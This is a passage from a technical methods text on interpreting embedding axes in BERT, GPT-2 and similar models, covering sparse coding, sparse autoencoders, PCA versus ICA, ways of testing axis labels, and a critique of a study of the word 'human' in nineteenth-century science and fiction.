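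Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, were early to apply this method to contextual embeddings. They learned one dictionary from all layers of a 12-layer BERT model, with λ = 0.27, and called its features "transformer factors". They gave common words less weight so that words like "the" would not dominate the dictionary. Training took about two days on a single graphics card.

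One factor activated on "left" in the sense of leaving. Yun and colleagues tested it on the Brown corpus, in which people have marked every word's part of speech. At layer 0, the factor's average activation was the same for the verb as for other uses of "left". The two kinds of use began to separate at layer 2, and by layer 4 the factor alone separated them almost completely.

They then trained a logistic regression on this one activation and compared it with two part-of-speech taggers. In the table, precision is the share of predicted verbs that are verbs, and recall is the share of actual verbs that the classifier finds.

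| Classifier for the verb "left" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged perceptron tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| One transformer factor, layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

The algorithm found this distinction without any grammatical labels. The comparison somewhat favors the factor, since the logistic regression only had to handle "left", while the taggers have to handle every word. The lead of 0.2 points over BERT is also too small to matter. Yun and colleagues picked this one factor as an illustration, so we can't estimate from it how many factors are this clean.

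Other factors respond to style. One is active for strings of adjectives, as in reviews that call an album exhilarating, ecstatic and thrilling. Its activation was 9.5 for one such sentence, 7.8 after Yun and colleagues deleted three of the adjectives, and 0 for an unrelated sentence. A pattern like this could well distinguish reviews from other genres.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding has to solve a separate minimisation problem for every hidden state. A sparse autoencoder instead trains a small network, called an encoder, to compute all the activations in one step. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations, much as in sparse coding (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Later versions keep only the *k* largest activations instead of penalising all of them, because the penalty makes activations too small.

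Sparse autoencoder features are not always reliable. Barez and colleagues describe how a specific feature can absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Larger dictionaries can also split one feature into several. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features, although frequent and semantically clear features tend to be more stable.

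Sparse autoencoders also need a lot of data. Liu and Han note that each one in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, needed 4 to 16 billion training tokens. The specification for "human" has 6,000 occurrences. A typical dictionary with eight times as many features as dimensions would have 6,144 features, more than one per sentence. It is more practical to run the sentences through a model that already has a public autoencoder and see which features differ between uses. Public autoencoders exist for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but these models are causal, so their features reflect only the text up to the target word. Another option is to reduce the data to perhaps 20 dimensions and apply ordinary sparse coding with a small dictionary.

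### A result that favours principal components

In *Investigating the Contextualised Word Embedding Dimensions Specified for Contextual and Temporal Semantic Changes*, Aida and Bollegala (2024) found principal components more useful than independent ones. They used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, and a version of it trained further to recognise whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

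Their first test used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "plane" in geometry and in "a worldly plane". They predicted that the word had the same meaning in both sentences if the distance between its two vectors was below a threshold. With the retrained model, fewer than 10 percent of the principal components worked as well as all the original coordinates. ICA did worse with both models.

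The second test compared the uses of 37 English words in 1810–1860 with those in 1960–2010. For the original XLM-RoBERTa, the top 10 percent of the principal components predicted human ratings of meaning change better than the full vectors did, and ICA again came last. ICA was effective, however, for Swedish, on which XLM-RoBERTa had too little training data, and for Latin, which the extra training did not include.

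The conflict with ICALens arises partly from the use of distances. Principal components preserve the original distances if the analyst keeps them all, and the leading ones preserve as much of the squared distance as possible. ICA gives every component the same variance, so a component that contains mostly noise affects the distance as much as an informative one. This changes the distances even if the analyst keeps every component. Sparse probing doesn't have this problem, because its classifier can learn a separate weight for each component.

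The methods also differ in how they select components. Sparse probing uses labels to pick the components that best match a concept. Aida and Bollegala took the first 5 or 10 percent in a fixed order, ranking principal components by eigenvalue and independent components by skewness. They warn that skewness may not reflect importance and that their result doesn't show that principal component analysis is better in general. Ranking by skewness can be badly misleading. In the table of rare usages and even splits, a usage in 1 percent of sentences has a skewness of 9.8, while an even split between two senses has zero and would come last.

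A difference in meaning may also involve many independent components. Liu and Han traced four uses of "bank" through GPT-2 and found no single component that contrasted money with rivers. The components they found included ones for finance, water, places and the preceding article "a", and each use had its own mixture. One of these components is enough to probe for finance, but measuring how far apart two uses are may require most of them.

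Aida and Bollegala used a standard FastICA implementation, the kind Liu and Han found unreliable, so a bad fit could explain some of ICA's poor performance. A fair test would apply both methods to the same vectors, check that ICA had converged, and use labels to select the components for both.

*SCDTour* (Aida and Bollegala, 2025) found that ICA axes were easier to interpret than principal components, but principal components were better at detecting changes in meaning. The study used older embeddings with one vector per word and period. To test interpretability, Aida and Bollegala added an unrelated word to the top words on each axis and asked language models to find it, which was easier for ICA axes. They describe the principal components as not interpretable. Their example is "graft", which once referred mostly to plants and later to transplants. With 100 axes, the strongest ICA axis for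 the earlier period had "pear", "sycamore" and "shrubbery" among its top words, while the corresponding principal component had "conceivable", "precaution" and "agatha". For the later period, neither method gave a readable axis.

### Applying this to one word

Unrotated principal components are the safer choice for measuring how far apart two uses are. To find readable axes, an analyst can keep the first 20 components and apply varimax or ICA to them. Neither method changes the subspace, so the choice affects only how the analyst describes the variation within it.

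The unrotated components are still worth reading. "Human" is often an adjective, as in "human nature", and often a noun. If the two uses are about equally common, the feature that separates them has lower kurtosis than noise, and varimax may mix it with other features.

Rotation and ICA are also more sensitive to unusual books. A book that supplies 1 percent of the sentences usually adds little variance, but after whitening these methods can select an axis that separates it from the other books, because the kurtosis of that axis could be as high as 98. Refitting the axes without some of the books and with other numbers of components is therefore especially important. If an axis disappears when one novel is removed, its label should refer to that novel.

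## Naming an axis from its top-scoring sentences

Refitting can show that an axis is stable, but not what its 768 numbers represent. To name the axis, an analyst has to work out what the sentences at one end have in common that the other sentences lack. People can see a pattern in almost any ten sentences, so most of the work is trying to prove a candidate name wrong.

### A procedure for one word

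A histogram of the scores helps show whether both poles need a name. Suppose a usage occurs in a share *f* of the sentences and shifts the word's vector by a distance *d* along the axis. After centring, sentences with the usage score about (1 − *f*)*d* and the rest score about −*fd*. If the usage occurs in 5 percent of sentences, the scores are about 0.95*d* and −0.05*d*. One pole then contains the usage and the other contains sentences with nothing special in common, so only the first needs a name. If the usage occurs in half of the sentences, the scores are about 0.5*d* and −0.5*d*, and both poles need a name.

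The analyst can then proceed as follows. The numbers are rules of thumb.

1. Sort the occurrences by score. Hide the genre, author and year, so that the label has to come from the sentences.
2. Read 20 sentences from each pole, with no more than two from any one book.
3. Read 20 sentences from the middle and 20 drawn at random from the whole sample.
4. Propose a label for each pole that needs one. With the scores hidden, use the labels to guess which of the random sentences score high or low.
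5. Write ten sentences that should score highly and ten near-copies that should not. Run them through the same model and compute their scores with the original average and axis.
6. Revise the label wherever a prediction failed, and test the new label on new sentences.

Suppose the highest-scoring uses of "window" all describe someone looking out at night. The analyst might label the axis "looking out of a window". But if the random sample also contains high-scoring sentences about people knocking or listening at a window, "a person at a window" is a better label. If that label is right, "She waited at the window" should score high and "She painted the window" should score lower.

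The fifth step is necessary because reading the top-scoring sentences can only reveal correlations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces many of the problems with top-scoring examples to this limitation. If every high-scoring sentence about a window is also set at night, only a new sentence about a window in daylight can show whether the window or the night raises the score. Invented sentences tend to be short and modern, which may affect their scores, so it is safer to include some real sentences from the sample with a single phrase changed.

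### What the ten highest scores leave out

Automatic labelling usually uses ten examples, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). In a sample of 6,000 occurrences with normally distributed scores, the ten highest scores are all more than about 2.9 standard deviations above the average. Together with the ten lowest, they account for only about 3.5 percent of the component's variance, so a label based on just these 20 sentences reflects very little of the variation it is supposed to describe.

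The top-scoring examples can also differ in kind from the rest. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from an image model. The pictures that activate one feature most strongly all show a tennis ball. At lower activations, the ball is often missing, and the pictures show green surfaces and court-like line markings. The name "tennis ball" fits the top examples but not many of the other pictures that activate the feature.

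*Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that when an axis combines several patterns, the label may depend on which one appears in the top-scoring sentences. Its remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this in a tool for checking automatic labels. For each feature, the user sees examples from four bands of activation strength, looks for a pattern before reading any label, and then compares that pattern with explanations from three language models.

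Kim and colleagues distinguish explanations that miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending, from those that miss a contextual one, such as topic or tone. Both mistakes can happen with a single word. A reader looking for themes could easily overlook that every high-scoring sentence has "a human" and every low-scoring one has "the human".

### The ICALens protocol

Liu and Han used a similar procedure to label the independent components they found with ICALens. The annotator first checks how much preceding text a component depends on. If it depends only on the token itself or a short phrase, the top examples and their immediate surroundings are usually enough to label it. Otherwise, the annotator reads more of the document and removes preceding text step by step to see when the score drops.

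The annotator then reads a fixed set of high-scoring examples and, if the pattern is unclear, adds examples from the middle of the range, near zero and on the opposite side. Each side of a component can have its own label. The annotator tests a proposed label on sentences that should activate the component and matched ones that should not, and revises it until it fits both the examples and the tests. The annotator also records how confident they are in the label and whether the component responds to a word, a phrase, a sentence or something broader.

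The table shows some of the tests on GPT-2 Small. The labels for the first two components apply to the negative side, so a large negative score is a strong response.

| Label | Test text | Expected response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After | "The puppy ran after the ball" | strong | −22.7 |
| After | The same sentence with "through" | weak | 1.5 |
| Scientific research, citation | A well-known AI paper in bibliography format | strong | −16.0 |
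| Scientific research, citation | A prose sentence about the same paper | weak | 0.1 |
| Gaming language | A team overwhelmed because its "tank" plays badly | strong | 16.4 |
| Gaming language | A team overwhelmed because its manager does not delegate | weak | −0.3 |

The citation tests also show that the first half of that label is too broad. Both texts are about scientific research, but only the one in bibliography format activates the component. A second expert later changed the label to "scientific reference-title final period".

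### How many components received a label

Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each of three models and labelled the side of each component that had the strongest example. Of the 150 components, 142 received a usable label. Annotators had high confidence in 127 of these labels, medium confidence in 8 and low confidence in 7. The remaining 8 were unclear.

A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new test sentences for each one. The expert found 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong, and scored 112 labels at least 8 out of 10. However, the expert knew the original label, wrote the tests and judged the results. A stricter check would have the expert pick the right label from a set that included labels from other components.

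The rates are for independent components, so they do not apply to principal components, and they may not apply to the independent components of a single word either. In 65 of the 150 components, the label mainly described a particular word or a surface form, such as an initial letter. Such components disappear when the analysis covers only occurrences of "human". The remaining components depend on context, which makes them harder to name.

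### How much context a component needs

Liu and Han call their measure of context the effective receptive field. They compute it for each component as follows:

1. Find the example with the largest absolute score. Collect all examples with the same sign and more than half that score, typically about 20.
2. For each example, give the model only the target token and compute the component's score again. Then add the preceding tokens one at a time, up to a total length of 11.
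3. Stop when the component has its original sign and is among the 15 strongest at the target token. Record the length. If this never happens, record 11.
4. Average the lengths over the examples.

The component for "after" has a value of 1.0, because the word alone is enough. A component for repeated section headers has a value of 7.7, because the model also has to process the earlier header. Components that need a lot of context are often most common in the middle layers.

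These components are harder to name because the relevant text may be far from the target token, and the reader doesn't know where to look. For example, ten sentences may have nothing in common near the word "human" but all come from passages that began with an argument. The list then looks incoherent, although the component may have a simple cause.

The results for Qwen 3.5 2B fit this explanation. All ten components without a high-confidence label have a value of at least 3.6, compared with only nine of the 40 that have one. The difference is less clear in Gemma 2 2B, where 14 components above the same threshold received high-confidence labels. Annotators can therefore often name context-dependent components with enough effort.

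An analyst would have to adapt the measure for BERT, for example by keeping only the target word and *k* words on each side, then increasing *k* until the score is close to its original value. Cropped sentences are unusual inputs, so the result is only a rough guide to where to look.

### Four uses of "bank"

Liu and Han traced four uses of "bank" through GPT-2, all from a short story about a woman called Maya. Two refer to a financial institution and two to the edge of a river. The table lists the strongest labelled components at layer 8, in order.

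| Meaning | Text just before "bank" | Labels of the strongest components |
|---|---|---|
| Money | "Maya stopped at the" | Financial; place, building; early position in the document; follows "the"; dollar, euro |
| River | "sitting on the grassy" | Water; follows "on"; financial; place, building; place, location |
| Money | "first a" | Financial; follows "a"; place, building; water |
| River | "accounts, and vaults, then a" | Place, building; follows "a"; financial; repetition; company, brand |

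For the last occurrence of "bank", a financial component is among the strongest and there is none for water, although the full phrase is about a bank "of earth holding the river in place". This is reasonable because GPT-2 is a causal model and has processed only the words up to "bank" at that point. The preceding words mention accounts and vaults, and the contrast between the two meanings is not yet complete.

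In a causal model, a word's embedding doesn't reflect the words after it, so an analyst should cut off each sentence after the target word before reading it. Someone who read the whole sentence might use those later words to wrongly count an occurrence as evidence against a label such as "financial". BERT's embeddings also reflect the words after the target, so the analyst should read the entire text that the model received.

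The example also shows how a label can be too narrow. A financial component at layer 6 is active at "bank", but also near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Its score stays close to zero in a sentence about studying at a library. If Liu and Han had looked only at "bank", they might have concluded that the component detects just that word.

### The word-intruder test

The word-intruder test measures whether the top examples of an axis belong together, without requiring anyone to name the axis. Aida and Bollegala used it to compare ICA axes with principal components. Musil and Mareček (2024) applied it to 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*. For each pole of each component, they took the four most extreme words and added an intruder, a word that scores highly on a different component. Three people then tried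 to pick out the intruder, which random guessing would do 20 percent of the time.

They also gave the test to language models, this time choosing the four words at random from the 20 most extreme. GPT-3.5 tended to pick words in certain positions, so they asked each question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and required at least three correct answers. A model that always picked the third word would get only one of the five answers right and fail.

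| Who took the test | Original coordinates | Principal components | Independent components |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | not tested | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4, on fewer examples | 27% | not tested | 51% |

The results for independent components are better than they look, because most of these components have only one meaningful pole. A judge that solved every test for that pole and guessed on the other would score 60 percent on average.

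The low score for principal components is an average over all 512. Musil and Mareček say it is low because the method packs as much information as possible into a few components, leaving mostly noise in the rest. The first 20 components may score much higher.

People can agree on a pattern and still be wrong. All three people chose the same wrong word for 8 percent of the poles of independent components. For the original coordinates, all three chose the same wrong word in 12 percent of cases and the right word in 9 percent.

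An analyst can adapt the test to a single word by showing a reader five sentences. Four come from the top 20 at one pole, and the fifth, the intruder, comes from the middle of the same axis. All five should come from the same genre and have similar lengths, or the reader may spot the intruder by its genre or length. If the reader finds the intruder, this shows that the pole is coherent, but the label still needs its own test.

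### Labels written by language models

A language model can also propose the labels. In their study of Llama 3, Musil and Mareček gave GPT-4o 30 words from one end of a component and asked for a short label, a single word if possible. Some labels were too general, such as "Names" for a group of female or Indian names. When the prompt didn't ask for a single word, the labels were usually longer and more specific.

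Most evidence on the accuracy of automatic labels comes from sparse autoencoder features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports two tests. Given examples of a feature, a model chose the right description from ten options 79.9 percent of the time. Given a description, it identified the feature's five snippets in a set of ten with 85.4 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance. The second test was fairly easy because the correct snippets were among the feature's strongest examples and the wrong ones came from other features.

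Many labels written from top-scoring passages are too narrow to cover passages that score lower. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 describe 512 features of Qwen3.6-27B, each from the 16 passages that activated it most in a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude then used each description to predict which of 40 new passages activated the feature, as half of them did. It recognised 71 percent of the activating passages and correctly rejected 91 percent of the others. In the weakest of four activation bands, it recognised only 37 percent.

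The labels were even narrower when the examples were less varied. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained another model to write texts that strongly activate a given feature, and these texts tended to resemble one another. Labels based on them fit only 38 percent of the activating passages, although they excluded 99 percent of the non-activating ones. For one feature, the generated texts were all about analyses that identified known and new compounds, and the label was limited to that topic. The label based on real passages covered scientific findings more generally and was much more accurate.

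The generated texts' lack of variety may not explain the whole gap. They were also shorter, and the test passages were the same kind of text as the real examples. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues selected the most varied generated texts, coverage rose only to about 40 percent.

Labels can also be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs without "Hello" in the data, the label will probably just be "Tom", and it will score perfectly when tested on the same data. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. This is consistent with the result for Qwen, because weakly activating examples reveal labels that are too narrow, while detecting overly broad ones requires examples that fit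 the label but do not activate the feature.

Newly written sentences can expose both errors. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with the automatic label "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to match this label did not activate the feature, because it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that did not respond to any newly written texts similar to their top examples, even though their labels scored above 0.9 on a standard test. Three of these features may have failed to respond because the new texts began with the relevant words.

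Liu and Han tested a public label for a Gemma feature, "positive affirmations and encouragement", by changing a sentence in stages. The feature's activation was 99.5 for a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel and beauty, 77.0 for the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 when the man was passionate about cars, football and video games instead. They concluded that "female-centered narrative" described the feature better. But changing the interests lowered the activation more than changing the gender did, so their label may also need revision.

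Language models also accept more features as valid than human experts do. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a model and a panel of three psychologists each reviewed 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists accepted 138, with 103 in common. The model accepted about three quarters of the features that the psychologists considered valid, but the psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the model's choices. The model is therefore more useful for narrowing down a long list than for making the final decision.

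For a single word, an analyst could give several models 40 sentences from across the score range and ask each model to name the axis. The analyst would then test the names on other sentences, including some with moderately high scores and some that seem to fit a name but score low.

A label should also state which texts it comes from. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) studied features whose labels describe a topic or meaning. These features failed to respond to the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, and nothing in the labels indicated this. "The body, in novels from 1800 to 1900" is therefore a better label than "the body" for an axis found only in those novels.

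## The word "human" in science and fiction, 1800 to 1900

Wang and colleagues applied multi-context analysis to the word "human" because its usage changed in important ways during the nineteenth century. They found two axes that appear in both science and fiction, but at different times. From this they inferred that fiction writers questioned what human nature is, that scientists responded by debating whether to treat humans as a species or as citizens, and that fiction writers later took up that debate. The two axes may well be real, but this history depends on several further assumptions, most of which could be tested on the same books.

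### Books, groups and vectors

The sentences come from Project Gutenberg, a volunteer-run digital library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Wang and colleagues used PG-19, a version that DeepMind cleaned and labelled with publication years. They sorted the books into science and fiction by searching their catalogue records for 27 science keywords and 17 fiction keywords. The science keywords included "physics", "geology" and "botany", but also "philosophy", "ethics", "political science" and "economics".

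Two genres and five twenty-year periods from 1800 to 1900 make ten groups. The methods section also lists a sixth period, 1900–1918, which would make twelve. The paper doesn't give the number of sentences or books in each group.

For each sentence, they ran the uncased base version of BERT and kept the last-layer vector for the first occurrence of "human". They then computed one covariance matrix per group and fitted ten axes. They report stability checks for the cancer data but not for "human".

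### The two shared axes

Most of the ten axes were present in several periods but only in one genre. The two exceptions were:

| | Human-nature axis | Species–citizens axis |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the paper | MCPC4 | MCPC6 |
| Top sentences at one pole | Human nature is unknown | Humans are natural objects, alongside geography and geology |
| Top sentences at the other pole | Routine statements about human nature | Humans have relations, rights and other social ties |
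| High weight in fiction | 1800–1820 | 1880–1900 |
| High weight in science | 1820–1840 | After the human-nature axis had peaked |

Wang and colleagues named the axes by reading the sentences and books with the most extreme scores. A book's score is the median of its sentences' scores. They don't describe testing whether the names fit other sentences.

The name of the human-nature axis particularly needs a test, because both poles are about human nature and differ mainly in attitude. Questions and negations could produce the same top sentences. "Who can understand human nature?" and "We all understand human nature" differ in both attitude and grammar, so comparing their scores can't show which of the two the axis tracks. "Human nature remains a mystery" expresses doubt in a plain statement. If its score is close to the question's, the name is probably right, but if it is close to the other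 statement's, the axis may track grammar.

### The comparison with ordinary components

Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary principal component analysis would have found the same two shared axes. They computed 50 components from all the science sentences, 50 from all the fiction and 50 from both together. They compared each component with each axis by cosine similarity, by how many of their top 200 sentences matched, and by the rank correlation across groups between the component's variance and the axis's weight. No component reproduced either axis on any of these measures.

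This is good evidence that no single component is the same as either axis, but the components could still contain the axes in mixed form. If a component is an even mixture of the human-nature axis and an equally strong, unrelated one, its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with those on the human-nature axis. With 6,000 sentences and normally distributed scores, the top-200 lists for the component and the axis share only about 36 percent of their sentences. Two components could together contain the axis exactly even if each had only this much overlap with it.

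A better check would be to project each shared axis onto the space spanned by all 50 components. If the projection keeps almost all of the axis, ordinary PCA had found the variation but spread it across several components. Varimax or independent component analysis might then recover the axis without any information about genre or period.

The methods section describes a separate analysis for each genre, with all periods combined, but not for each of the ten groups, so a component specific to fiction in 1800–1820 might have gone unnoticed.

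### What the weights show

Wang and colleagues call any axis along which a word's vectors vary a "debate", so two authors who have never heard of each other can be part of one. In their abstract, however, Wang and colleagues write of "a discussion between science and fiction over decades", which suggests that writers in one genre responded to those in the other.

An axis's weight in a group reflects how widely the uses of "human" are spread along it. In a set of novels, the weight is the same whether 10 percent or 90 percent of the uses question human nature while the rest take it for granted. If every use questioned human nature in the same way, the weight would be zero.

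The high weight in fiction in 1800–1820 therefore means that novels differed in how they wrote about human nature. It doesn't mean that novels mostly questioned it, or that they questioned it more than scientific books did. Testing those claims would require the average scores, which the method leaves out but which are easy to compute afterwards by scoring all the sentences relative to one overall average. Wang and colleagues show the distribution of book scores by genre and period for the species–citizens axis, but not for the human-nature axis.

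The weights also don't connect the supposed question to its answer; the only links are the order in time and the names of the axes. The model treats scores on different axes as uncorrelated within each group, so it gives no reason to think that sentences questioning human nature lean towards either species or citizens.

The order of the peaks could be a coincidence. Two axes and two genres give four peaks. If each fell at random into one of five periods, all four would be in different periods 19 percent of the time, and they would be in the order the study found 0.8 percent of the time. But Wang and colleagues didn't predict that order in advance, and other orders would also have suggested a story of influence. A fairer test would repeatedly shuffle the publication dates among the books in each genre, refit the model and count how often an equally neat order appears.

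### Darwin and Huxley

Wang and colleagues write that Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* started the species–citizens debate. Their main evidence is Thomas Henry Huxley's magazine article *Time and Life*, which discusses Darwin's book and appeared a month after it. The article's median score is a clear peak in 1859.

The periods are too long to test this claim. Darwin's book came out on 24 November 1859, so only the last five weeks of the 1840–1860 period could reflect its influence. If the weight in science was already high in that period, something earlier must have caused it. One candidate is Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, an 1844 bestseller about evolution. Splitting the sample at the end of November 1859 and using five-year periods would help if there are enough books.

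Huxley's article may also stand out because it is short. Suppose sentence scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The median score of 5 sentences then has a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 0.09 for 200 sentences. Among 100 works that don't really differ, the highest median would be about 1.3 above average if each work had 5 sentences, but only 0.2 if each had 200. The article should be compared with works that use "human" about as many times.

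Even a reliable score would only locate one article near one pole. It wouldn't show that other scientific writers began to disagree.

### Which books are in the groups

Volunteers choose which books Project Gutenberg digitises, so its collection isn't a random sample of nineteenth-century publishing. *A Word Embedding Model of One’s Own* started with 4,719 titles from Wikipedia's lists of British novels published between 1800 and 1922, and kept 289 that were available from Project Gutenberg. That share probably understates the library's coverage of the listed novels. Rudyard Kipling's *Kim*, for example, is in the library but not among the novels kept for 1901.

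The selection of texts matters most if it differs between periods. H. G. Wells published *The Time Machine*, *The Island of Doctor Moreau* and *The War of the Worlds* between 1895 and 1898. All three treat humans as one species among others, and volunteers had good reason to digitise them because they are still popular. If these novels are in the sample, they could explain much of the axis's weight in fiction in 1880–1900, even if most novelists of the time ignored the subject. Refitting the model with a different author left out each time would test this.

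Wang and colleagues note that many of the highest-scoring works are books for children and young adults. A change in the number of such books could therefore change the weights in fiction even if novels for adults kept using "human" in the same way.

Duplicates are another risk because they give some books extra influence. According to *Computationally Identifying Similar Books in Project Gutenberg* (2017), the library as a whole is "a soup of duplicates", partly because it holds both complete versions and older ones that volunteers had split into parts. PG-19 is a cleaned version, but some duplicates may remain.

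The keyword search could also put books in the wrong genre if it matched parts of words. "Psychological fiction", a common catalogue heading for novels, contains "logic", and "revolution" contains "evolution", so some novels and political histories would count as science. A published list of the books in each group would show whether this happened.

Science is a very broad category even when every book is labeled correctly. Geology books discuss humans alongside rocks and rivers, while political books discuss people's rights. Pooling these subjects, like pooling two genres, adds variance because their averages differ. That difference could give the species–citizens axis a high weight even if geologists and political writers never disagreed.

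It would help to split the variance along the axis into variance between books and variance within them. If most of it is within books, individual authors were contrasting the two views, which is closer to a debate in the ordinary sense. The analyst could also refit the model without philosophy and the social sciences. If the human-nature axis then loses its weight in 1820–1840, the writers who "addressed" the question were not scientists in the modern sense. Philosophers had been writing about human nature long before 1800, so fiction would hardly be needed to explain their interest in it.

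### Small groups and older prose

The history starts with fiction from 1800–1820, probably one of the smaller groups. The fitting procedure minimises the average error over all the covariance matrices, regardless of how many sentences each is based on. A noisy matrix from a small group therefore affects the axes as much as an accurate one from a group of similar variance.

The number of books matters more than the number of sentences. With 400 independent sentences and normally distributed scores, the standard error of a variance is about 7 percent of its value. But sentences from the same book tend to be similar. If nearly all the variation along an axis is between books and the group has ten books of equal size, the standard error is about 47 percent. One period could then easily have twice the weight of the next by chance. An analyst can estimate this uncertainty by resampling whole books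 and refitting the model each time, then report a range for every weight.

BERT is another possible source of error because it learned mostly from modern English, in Wikipedia and a collection of recent novels. It may represent older phrasing less consistently, which could change the weights over time even if writers' use of "human" stayed the same. Repeating the study with a model trained on nineteenth-century books would test this. Another test would be to run the same analysis on control words such as "window". If their shared axes rise and fall in the same periods as those for "human", the cause is probably the model or the choice of books.

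### Separating the explanations

The rise of the species–citizens axis in fiction after 1880 has at least four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Novelists took up a scientific debate | Novels that mention Darwin or evolution account for most of the rise |
| Both genres responded to the same events | Novels without such references show a similar rise, as do newspapers and sermons |
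| The mix of books changed | Authors who published both before and after 1880 show no change |
| A few authors dominate the result | The rise disappears without them |

Wang and colleagues allow for the second explanation, writing that the debates respond to shared historical and political conditions as well as crossing between genres. The first prediction is also a weaker test of influence than it seems, because a novelist could mention Darwin and still have learned to write about humans as a species elsewhere. Letters, reviews and direct quotations would be better evidence, and a search for them could sensibly start with the highest-scoring novels.

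## Testing whether a name holds in another genre

Wang and colleagues gave each shared axis one name for both science and fiction. But an experiment on BERT shows how easily a name that clearly fits the highest-scoring sentences in one genre can fail to fit another.

### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, investigated whether single neurons in BERT have meanings that people can recognise. They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia passages and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they kept the last-layer vector of the special token that BERT adds at the start, and they treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron.

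On Quora, the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. A name based on only one corpus would have been clear, but wrong for the others.

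To see how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators lists of ten sentences from one corpus. Each list contained either the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each list, knowing the corpus but not the type of list.

| Type of list | Lists | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences per pattern |
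|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a coherent list of top sentences is not evidence that an axis is special. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

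The samples are small, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, about 61 to 91 percent for the 80 percent figure and about 5 to 31 percent for the 14 percent figure. Top-ten lists still clearly differ from random sentences, but the data can't show whether neurons are slightly better or worse than random directions. The study mentions 25 neurons, but its counts for the four corpora add up to 25, so 25 probably refers to lists, not neurons. If each neuron had a list in every corpus, the average of 2.5 patterns comes from only about six neurons.

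The top-ten lists from novels were the hardest to interpret. Both annotators found a pattern in only 5 of the 12, compared with 18 of the 20 lists from the question-answering passages.

### Why the lists mislead

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons, one of which is that the corpora occupy different regions of the embedding space. A linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The top sentences from two corpora can therefore be far apart and unrelated, even if their scores on the axis are similar.

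Another reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest out in any direction often come from the same cluster, so they share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Suppose the sentences furthest along an axis are about human sacrifice in novels, but about human skulls in scientific books. Someone reading the sentences from novels would name the axis differently from someone reading those from scientific books, and neither name would describe what changes along the axis.

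To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar each top sentence was to the other top sentences and to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. The two distributions of similarity overlapped more for lists with a pattern (0.026) than for lists without one (0.010), a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0004). But complete overlap would be 1, so even in lists with a pattern, most top sentences were much less similar to each other than to their nearest neighbours. Clustering therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

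Unusual sentences also appeared on many lists. On Quora, the 1 percent of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 percent of the places in the top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing the most distant 10 percent of sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

The last reason is that people see patterns where there are none. The most generous annotator reported 1.6 patterns per list and the strictest 0.56.

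### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A **global concept** has a direction along which it becomes more common, wherever one starts in the space.
- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but it works only in the region where the sentences of one dataset lie.
- A **local concept** has no direction. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but moving further along any particular axis doesn't lead to more of them.

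If genres replace datasets, a dataset-level concept is an axis whose name holds in one genre. A local concept is better described as a cluster. The decomposition in *From Directions to Regions* (2026) allows for local concepts by dividing the space into regions, each with a few axes of its own.

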